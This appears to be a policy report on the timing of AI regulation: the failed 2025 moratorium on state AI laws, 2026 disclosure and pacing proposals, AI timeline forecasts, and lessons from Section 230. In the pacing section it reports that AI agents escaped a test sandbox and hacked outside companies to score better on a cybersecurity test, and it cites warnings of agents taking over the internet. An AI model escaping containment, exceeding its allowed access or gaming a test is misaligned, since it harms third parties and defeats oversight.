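Supporters of the moratorium said it was too early for dozens of states to write conflicting rules. Opponents said ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators had been much more divided than that vote suggests, and the senator whose opposition defeated the moratorium had reasons other than timing.

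### From the House ban to the Senate vote

The moratorium was part of President Trump's budget bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The text quoted in the Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The House later limited this to AI in interstate commerce and exempted laws with criminal penalties. It passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*).

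The section of the bill containing the moratorium, reproduced in the coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, said it would be nonsensical to spend that money on AI while state laws interfered with its use. The link to spending mattered because Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority but excludes provisions unrelated to the budget.

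In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the ban a condition of federal funding. His June 5 text offered $500 million for AI infrastructure to states that paused their AI rules, as Roll Call (2025) reported. The money would come through BEAD, a $42 billion federal program to extend broadband. The committee later renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025), but it would still have lasted ten years.

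The two sides disagreed about how much money a state would lose by refusing the moratorium. Cruz's office called the $500 million "optional" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, told Axios that the wording covered the entire $42 billion. Texas, Cruz's own state, had just enacted a sweeping AI law that would probably have jeopardized its share of the AI money, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

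Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium from the start. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt general laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or image. The voice and image exemption mattered in Nashville, where musicians had won a state law against AI copies of their voices. By Monday night she had dropped the deal and joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate adopted the amendment after 4 a.m. on July 1, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

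### The case for a pause

Obernolte made the supporters' best timing argument at a hearing on May 21, the day before the House vote (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). He compared AI with privacy, where states had passed their own laws while Congress debated. He said the states "got out ahead of us," now felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks," and were blocking a national privacy law. He wanted a moratorium to prevent the same thing from happening with AI.

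This is an early-window argument about laws instead of technology. Collingridge wrote about owners and users who acquire an interest in keeping a technology as it is, and Obernolte thought state officials acquire the same interest in keeping their statutes. If he was right, Congress could have set a national rule fairly easily in 2025 but would struggle once thirty states had their own.

The history of the privacy bill only partly supports him. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had worked on it, told the hearing that Republican leaders killed it as soon as big technology companies lobbied against it. Gus Bilirakis, the subcommittee's Republican chair, replied that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier version, and neither member blamed the states.

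The fight over the moratorium is better evidence for Obernolte's claim. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and so did 260 state legislators. State officials will clearly defend their power to legislate, even against their own party. But the moratorium would have banned state laws without adding federal rules, so their opposition doesn't show how they would have responded to a decent national law.

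Other supporters wanted more time. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the hearing, "We should not be in a rush to regulate," and suggested "taking a timeout" to discuss AI at the federal level. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that TechNet, a technology trade association, also said a pause would help Congress build a framework.

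Supporters of the moratorium could point to Colorado as a state that had moved too soon. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a law against discrimination by AI systems, though he worried that it would burden developers. A year later, after the legislature had failed to fix the law, he wanted a special session to do so. He also endorsed a federal moratorium, as Thierer noted in *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*. Colorado was struggling to revise the law before it was even due to take effect, in February 2026. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, defended the law at the hearing as a set of basic disclosures and impact assessments.

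Supporters of the moratorium cited the number of state bills as evidence of urgency. Obernolte said states had introduced more than a thousand since January. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) counted about 550 that same month, presumably using a narrower definition. Most bills never become law. When the Senate voted, states had nearly 100 AI laws, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, and none was a frontier AI law like California's SB 53.

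The patchwork of state laws was still only a prediction for the companies that build the largest models. This is consistent with Obernolte's argument, because he wanted Congress to act before the states did. The prediction has been only partly right so far, since Illinois modeled most of its frontier AI law on those of California and New York.

Thierer's argument had weakened since April. In his testimony on May 21, he mentioned only "breathing space" for innovators and a national market, and no longer said that policymakers would use the time to study AI's problems. In the written version, he still used the phrase "learning period" but didn't say who would learn what. The House provision didn't fund such a study either, since its $500 million was for computer systems. A pause without a plan for learning might still help companies, but it is hard to defend as preparation for better rules.

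Cruz relied less on timing. His committee argued, in talking points quoted by Reason, that the moratorium would keep states from "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". This is an objection to certain laws at any date, since they would presumably have the same effect in 2035.

Competition with China can be a reason to delay regulation if the race is close and likely to be short. Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst told the hearing that Chinese models were 85 to 90% of the way to the best American ones. He said that models changed every three to six months, so a company that fell even a few months behind would be in trouble. But he also said that disclosure requirements could be mandatory if they were federal, minimal and written with the industry's help.

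### The case against ten years

Opponents of the moratorium drew the opposite conclusion from the same rapid change. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, told the hearing, "Three months is a long time, 10 years is an infinity." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the argument more fully in a *New York Times* article in June. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year moratorium. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off".

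This is a strong objection to the length of the moratorium. If the House version had become law in July 2025, it would have lasted until mid-2035. Until then, California probably couldn't have used the emergency shutdown powers that Newsom's 2026 report recommended, however dangerous the models became.

Rapid change is a weaker argument for passing state laws than for opposing the moratorium. A rule written for the models of 2025 may be useless by 2027, whether a state or Congress wrote it. But a state can amend its own law at the next session, while under the moratorium it would have had to persuade Congress to restore its power to act.

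Obernolte conceded much of this. "No one wants this to be 10 years," he said, and he would have loved a pause of "months, not years". He defended the longer period as a way to motivate everyone to negotiate a federal law. Trahan thought it would instead give Congress another reason not to act "urgently or even in time".

Trahan's prediction seems more plausible. Under a long ban, AI companies would already have most of what they wanted from Congress, and the consumer and child safety groups that Congress had disappointed for years would have the most reason to demand a federal law. Without a ban, each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal law. Chamber of Progress's request for federal standards after the 2026 elections fits this pattern, although the coalition may have had other motives.

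Opponents also argued that only the states were acting. On June 3, 260 legislators from all 50 states, almost evenly split between the parties, asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. They said Congress could hardly ask the states to wait for it, "given the long absence of federal action to address privacy and social media harms". They also wanted to keep their power to respond to AI, which they said would raise some of the most important policy questions of the next decade.

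At the House hearing, Schrier cited the damage social media had done to children because nobody dealt with algorithms that promote outrage and conspiracy theories. Politicians in Europe and California had used the example of social media to argue that governments should act sooner. In the moratorium fight, the example served mainly as evidence that Congress was unreliable, which is an argument about who should legislate.

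Supporters could answer that Congress had just passed an AI law. Two days before the hearing, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images, including AI-generated ones, shared without the subject's consent. The House had approved it 409 to 2. Kak replied that states had acted on deepfakes well before Congress did. The act shows that Congress can pass a narrow law against a harm that almost everybody condemns, but it gives little evidence of how quickly Congress could agree on rules for frontier models. Congress still hadn't passed any by late 2026.

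Several opponents pointed to harms that no later law could repair. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that a moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Kak discussed the same death at the hearing and said that prevention was the only cure for some harms. Irreversible harm gives a government a good reason to act before more people suffer it, even if regulating chatbots would be just as easy in five years.

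### Whose choices each side wanted to protect

Both sides said they were protecting the country's freedom to decide later. Obernolte wanted to keep Congress from being constrained by state laws, which he expected to gain defenders as they aged. State legislators feared that Congress might take away their power for a decade and then not act itself. Cantwell said that removing the moratorium would help senators "to work together nationally" on a federal framework, and TechNet had made the same argument for keeping it.

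Judged by legal powers alone, the opponents had the better argument. Congress can override state AI laws in any year, however many there are, but the states could not have overridden the moratorium. Obernolte argued that Congress may have a power and still find it politically impossible to use. He was right to worry about this, but his own proposal had the same problem, because an industry that had planned around ten years without state rules would have fought to extend the moratorium. The internet tax ban that Thierer cited at the hearing as a model had started as a temporary measure.

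The moratorium also had a problem usually associated with early regulation, the difficulty of defining the technology. Cantwell's staff argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that the broad definition of "artificial intelligence" covered machines that dial telephone numbers. On that reading, the moratorium would have suspended a 1981 Arkansas law against automated telemarketing calls. A court might have disagreed, but the difficulty of defining AI can make a ban on AI laws too broad, just as it can with an AI law.

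Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, was unusual in discussing how Congress should correct its mistakes. He told the House hearing that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability, had made sense when the internet was new. Congress was supposed to revisit such laws "over and over until we get it right", he said, but it hadn't. His example should worry both sides, because an early law can remain unrevised whether it restricts companies or protects them.

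### Timing among the other arguments

Most people in this debate gave several reasons at once. A simple test for a timing argument is whether it would be weaker if AI were changing slowly or if state laws were easy to replace later.

| Kind of argument | For the moratorium | Against the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Obernolte: state laws would entrench themselves and block a federal one | Amodei: nobody can predict what AI will need over ten years |
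| Federalism | Sam Altman of OpenAI: complying with 50 sets of rules is hard to imagine | State legislators: states can test policies and respond faster than Congress |
| Child safety | Cruz: the five-year compromise "protected kids" | Blackburn: Congress must pass its own protections before blocking the states |
| Industry favoritism | Obernolte: the pause was for small startups, since large companies can handle state rules | Senator Ed Markey: it would "pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires" |

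Cruz's warning about European regulation was an argument about what good AI policy looks like, so it doesn't fit any of these rows. Much of the talk about China was the same kind of argument.

Altman's complaint is also hard to reconcile with Obernolte's defense of startups. Obernolte told the hearing that big technology companies had the sophistication to deal with a thousand state laws, while "two innovators in a garage" did not. But OpenAI and Google had both argued for blocking state rules, as Perrigo and Chow (2025) reported in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*. Startups might still have gained more from a moratorium in proportion to their size, but Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had some reason to see it as a favor to large companies as well.

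Opponents of the moratorium from different parties agreed most closely on the order in which Congress should act. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, told Republicans at the House hearing that they were "putting the cart before the horse" by overriding state laws before they had a federal one. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that overriding some state laws as part of a federal framework was open to debate, but said this proposal had "nothing to offer" on federal rules, according to MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Trahan attacked the ban but also called a patchwork of state laws bad for innovation and consumers. In June 2026 she and Obernolte released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years.

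Some people want Congress to pass AI legislation before it overrides state AI laws. They can hold this view whether they think the window for regulating AI will close next year or in 2050.

### What the 99–1 vote shows

Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium thought ten years was too long. Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that after Blackburn withdrew, Cruz acknowledged that many senators would rather avoid a vote on the question. Republican supporters could see that they would lose, and few politicians want to be on record for a losing proposal that 17 of their party's governors oppose. Tillis cast the only vote against removal, and a person with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that he may have done so by mistake.

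Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. He had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, an opponent of the moratorium who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said it had looked as if it might survive just hours before the vote. Most Democrats opposed it, so Republicans could lose only a few of their own members, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky were already resisting. The Senate was probably closely divided until the compromise failed.

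Blackburn's reasons are therefore the most informative. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her as saying that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. Since such legislation would itself override state laws, she was objecting to the lack of federal protections rather than to national rules in principle.

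On the Senate floor, Blackburn said, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." Her argument was about Congress's record rather than the speed of AI, but it undermines the supporters' case for a pause. A moratorium meant to give Congress time to write a law is useful only if Congress will write one. If she was right, the choice between a five-year and a ten-year moratorium would have made little difference to how much federal law Congress passed.

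The reaction to the failed compromise also suggests that the moratorium's length mattered less than the scope of its exemption for general laws. Cruz and Blackburn had cut the moratorium from ten years to five, which should have satisfied at least some people who mainly objected to its length. But 140 mostly left-leaning advocacy groups attacked the wording of the exemption, which protected general laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The groups warned that companies would use this phrase to challenge nearly any state law in court. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, also focused on the exemption, telling Reason that it made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive.

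Five years is still a long time in AI, so Amodei and Schrier could reasonably have rejected the compromise on timing grounds too. Congress never voted on a six-month pause tied to a specific federal bill, which would have been a better test of how many opponents cared mainly about timing.

The House vote is also a poor measure of opinion, because members were voting on taxes, Medicaid and immigration as well as AI. The bill passed by a single vote. By the time of the Senate vote, some House Republicans, including Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, were threatening to vote against the final bill if it contained the moratorium, according to Andrews.

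### The defense bill and the December executive order

Supporters tried again in the fall. In September, Adam Thierer told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress "needs to act promptly" on a national framework (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). In November, Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so it is a good vehicle for a proposal that might fail alone. Trump now publicly backed the effort, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

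On November 25, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urged Congress to leave the moratorium out. They cited scams, deepfakes and harmful chatbot conversations with children, according to a summary by their national association, NAAG (2025). They also warned that rushing into a broad override could keep states from responding quickly to new risks, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). The Chamber of Commerce had also warned against haste in May, but its concern was rushing to regulate.

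The next day, members of Congress opposed both the defense bill plan and an executive order the White House was considering, in a letter published by Matsui (2025), a California Democrat in the House. They described the 99–1 vote as a clear message that Congress should not freeze state protections, "least of all when there are no meaningful federal protections in place". The quoted clause describes the July vote more accurately than the broader claim before it, because Blackburn had objected specifically to the lack of federal protections.

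Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed the executive order. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened the states that had them with the loss of some broadband funds. It also directed the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave child safety laws alone. That exception suggests the White House had learned from Blackburn's objection.

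The order presented these steps as necessary until Congress set a national standard, so the administration had moved from asking everyone to wait to trying to stop the states before more of them passed laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway, and Illinois enacted a frontier AI law the following summer.

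## The case that disclosure laws do too little in the time left

After the moratorium failed, the states that regulated frontier AI relied mainly on disclosure. In 2026, some supporters of those laws, including the legislators who sponsored them, began asking for much more.

A disclosure law reduces risk mostly by making companies reveal what they know, so that legislators can use it to write stricter rules. If AI becomes much harder to control before legislators write those rules, disclosure will have achieved little. People who hold this view accept the early-window argument but think lawmakers have used the window to pass the wrong kind of law.

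### Demands for evidence as a cause of delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes demands for strong evidence of harm before regulating AI, including those in Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and in a letter against the bill from California members of Congress. It argues that a legislature may end up waiting for evidence that nobody has a reason to produce.

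Companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Researchers, too, may have a stake in the outcome. A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors, among them Fei-Fei Li, who co-led California's working group. A later note said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

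Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess which of several quotations came from the AI debate and which from older fights over tobacco and climate change. In 1965 a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and the California members' letter sounds similar. But someone with honest doubts would use much the same words, so we can't tell from the resemblance who is stalling.

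Their remedy distinguishes "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how developers do it. They concede that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence with little burden. They list 15 measures, including a register of frontier models, incident reports and independent risk assessments.

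So the paper mostly supports disclosure laws, as California's working group later did. Anyone arguing that such laws do too little also has to show that there is now enough evidence to justify substantive rules.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that disclosure laws were no longer enough. He cited Collingridge's dilemma and said that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most serious risks. Anthropic had therefore backed disclosure laws, hoping they would produce the evidence for "smart legislation" later. "However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote. He wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and Anthropic put both into a draft federal bill.

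His main evidence was the danger that Mythos posed to computer security, which Anthropic would have known about without a disclosure law. The example supports stricter rules, but it doesn't show that the disclosure laws had served the purpose he gave for them.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In June, Amodei still warned against getting "ahead of ourselves" with harsher measures. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said afterward, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

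That month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. Amodei signed it and followed it with two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November. The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws made their own appeal on September 3 (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

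| Proposal | Who should act | Request | Deadline or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | US government | Support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development | None |
| Bores and colleagues, September | Frontier AI companies | Negotiate a joint pacing agreement that third parties can verify | Start "immediately"; continue until safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability |
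| Amodei, September | Companies, then democratic governments, then rival powers | Outside evaluators inside each company, shared limits on the pace of progress, global coordination | No date, but a warning about the next 6–12 months |
| Amodei, November | US lawmakers | Risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing | Under the speed limit, a wait of perhaps 60–90 days for each much more capable model |

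The employees asked only for the means to slow down. They explained that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In June, Anthropic had likewise said it favored a pause only if leading developers in several countries stopped too, Fortune reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that without groundwork in advance "it will be too late" to coordinate (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Such preparation is worth having even if nobody knows when it will be needed. But one signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad version could make things worse.

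In his September essay, Amodei gave a cause and a rough date for the closing of the early window, which speeches about it usually leave out. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and that this could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. His worry, like the evidence dilemma that Bengio's group described, is about sudden danger rather than entrenchment.

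He also thought the window had only recently opened. He believed that when people called for a pause in 2023, the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and that slowing down then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

The speed limit in the November essay is meant to stop AI models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

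Even the longer wait may not delay automation much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. These are medians from wide ranges, based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

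### The sponsors' letter and their own laws

Five legislators, including Scott Wiener, Alex Bores, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, signed the September letter. They described their laws as the strongest state-level frontier AI safety laws in the country so far. But they also wrote that coordinated pacing efforts were "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe. If they meant this literally, they did not expect their own laws to prevent one.

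The letter doesn't prove that the laws had failed. California's had been in force for eight months, and the governor of Illinois had signed his state's only in July. The sponsors also said a pacing agreement would not replace government action, but they wanted companies to go first because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

That is still a large concession from Wiener in particular. In 2023 he wanted California to get ahead of the risks and "not play catch up". Three years later, with his law in force, he wanted companies to act instead of racing on "while governments work to catch up" (Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

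The sponsors named no penalty for a company that refused to join, and no measure of when safety research would have caught up. Dragoș Tudorache had blamed Europe's trouble with misinformation on this kind of voluntary promise. Within a week of the letter, Bores wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

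An agreement among competitors may also be illegal. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support, and later in September four chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit over the companies' talk of slowing down. The companies may therefore need permission to coordinate from the same government that the sponsors had considered too slow when they turned to the companies.

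### Regulatory capture and self-interest

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry was shaping regulation to suit itself. Anthropic could well benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A blogger wrote that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in (*Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026).

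Some details of the plan don't fit the charge well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stronger safety rules in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would normally ask for the opposite. Whatever Anthropic's motives are, they are weak evidence of how soon AI will be able to automate its own research.

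Karpf's own objection is more useful to a legislator because it concerns enforcement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. This argument for binding law applies to the sponsors' voluntary agreement as much as to Anthropic's promises.

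### Whether anything stronger could have passed

Amodei defended the disclosure laws he now wants to go beyond. In his June essay he wrote that such measures "felt like all that was possible", because most policymakers weren't convinced that AI was unusual and nobody knew enough to design better rules. If he is right, the alternative to a disclosure law was usually no law, so supporters didn't waste time by settling for one.

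Events in Washington give this view some support. In September 2026, after months of alarming incidents, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" that month, then signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the leading companies.

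The limit was less firm in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047, which went well beyond disclosure, and only Newsom's veto stopped it. Illinois added outside audits less than a year after California enacted SB 53. So far, a mild law has not kept legislators from passing a somewhat stronger one.

### Forecasts of the time left

Skeptics can also point to past alarms. The blogger who found Anthropic's proposal convenient recalled that some of the same people had worried in 2019 about GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that now "seems quaint, not dangerous", but allowed that they might be right this time. The false alarm about GPT-2 is a reason to check their forecasts carefully, but the comparison is limited because GPT-2 never broke into other companies' computers.

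The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecasters' dates have moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the same three forecasters made only slight changes and felt "somewhat more confident" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The sharp revision came less than three months later and relied heavily on an estimate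 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. The estimate came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

The forecast could easily be wrong because it depends so much on one uncertain number. But all three of these 2026 revisions moved the dates earlier, so the group's recent record is a poor reason to expect more time.

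Other forecasters expect more time. In a November debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both groups answered in April and May, before the summer's incidents, and the milestones differ, so the forecasts aren't directly comparable.

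California's disclosure law took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047. Another round of legislation at that pace would finish too late if Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months is right, but the state has time for about ten rounds if full automation arrives in 2040.

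## Whether social media was regulated too late and whether AI is comparable

Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 yet, but social media has more than twenty years of history. Legislators who say that government acted too late on social media, and must not repeat the mistake with AI, are making four claims:

1. Rules for social media would have been cheap to impose early on.
2. Lawmakers missed that chance.
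3. Later attempts at control failed or cost much more.
4. AI will follow the same course.

The history supports the first two claims best for data privacy, and much less for the features people now blame for hurting teenagers. The comparison with AI fits consumer chatbots better than it fits the dangers that frontier AI laws address.

### Section 230, an early law that stuck

Congress did legislate early. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's allegedly defamatory message. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, the court treated Prodigy as a publisher because the company used screening software and "Board Leaders" to moderate its message boards. The ruling seemed to punish a company for trying to moderate. Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote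 Section 230 to undo the ruling, and Congress passed it in 1996.

Under Section 230, an online service can't be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts. So a person defamed on Facebook can sue whoever wrote the post but usually can't sue Facebook. The law also protects services that remove material they consider objectionable. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the law bars lawsuits over a publisher's traditional decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* notes that other courts widely adopted this reading.

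By then the legal basis of social media was in place, seven years before Facebook existed. Dick Gephardt, who led the House Democrats in 1996 and voted for the law, now wants to "correct the action" he took. According to *Section 230 turns 30* (2026), he says lawmakers at the time had no idea what algorithms were or how they would hold people's attention for hours. This is Collingridge's information problem, and it led Congress to protect an industry too broadly rather than restrict it too much.

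Section 230 has been hard to correct. In 2018 Congress removed its protection against certain sex trafficking claims. Members introduced dozens of bills to change the law again over the next three Congresses, and Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* lists all of them as no longer pending.

The main obstacle is that critics want opposite things. Cox (2020) recalls that people on the left complained that Facebook did too little about Russian disinformation, while the Trump administration complained of censorship. A bill that made platforms liable for leaving posts up would please one group and alarm the other. The law also has defenders outside technology companies. Cox (2022) explains in *Section 230 Retrospective* that the American Civil Liberties Union opposes amending the law because it lets platforms host controversial speech without constant fear of lawsuits. The Washington Times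 (2026) reports that experts warn that without the law, platforms might censor too much or stop moderating altogether.

In December 2025, Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. Its ten sponsors include Richard Blumenthal, Josh Hawley and Peter Welch, who all discussed AI at the 2023 Senate hearing (U.S. Senate, *Sunset Section 230 Act*, 2025). Durbin said the deadline would "force Big Tech to come to the table" (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2025). After thirty years, the senators still had no agreed replacement for Section 230 and hoped the threat of repeal would produce one.

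The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 is a more encouraging early law. It requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Congress let the Federal Trade Commission write the detailed rules, and the commission updated them in 2013 and 2025 as technology changed. But Congress put the age limit in the statute, so the commission could not extend the same protection to teenagers.

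### What lawmakers could have done early

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, doubts that lawmakers missed an obvious chance to regulate social media. Its 2025 rebuttal, *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, makes three objections. First, people disagree about what a better online world would look like, since some want platforms to remove more posts and others want fewer removed. Second, people who share a goal disagree about how to reach it. Third, rules can backfire, as when a law against online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger. ITIF asks how policymakers could have agreed 20 years ago, "without the knowledge we have today".

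In July 2006 the House voted 410 to 15 for an early social media bill that would have made schools and libraries that took federal internet subsidies block children's access to social networking sites and chat rooms. Members were worried about sexual predators on MySpace. The bill died in the Senate. If it had passed, it would have done nothing about teenagers using Instagram at home. Instagram and most of the features that parents now complain about didn't exist yet. Facebook added its news feed two months after the House vote and its "like" button in 2009.

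The bill addressed a real problem but would have missed most of what people later regretted.

Privacy is a much better example of a missed chance. In May 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a general law on online privacy, and Congress didn't pass one. ITIF itself says Congress should have passed a national privacy law "years ago". Such a law might also have affected how the platforms made money. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier and Sanders 2024) explains that social media companies' reliance on advertising led them to personalize ads, which required more and more surveillance. In 2000 very few companies depended on advertising based on surveillance. By 2012, when Facebook had a billion users, a strict privacy law would have threatened one of the largest businesses in the country.

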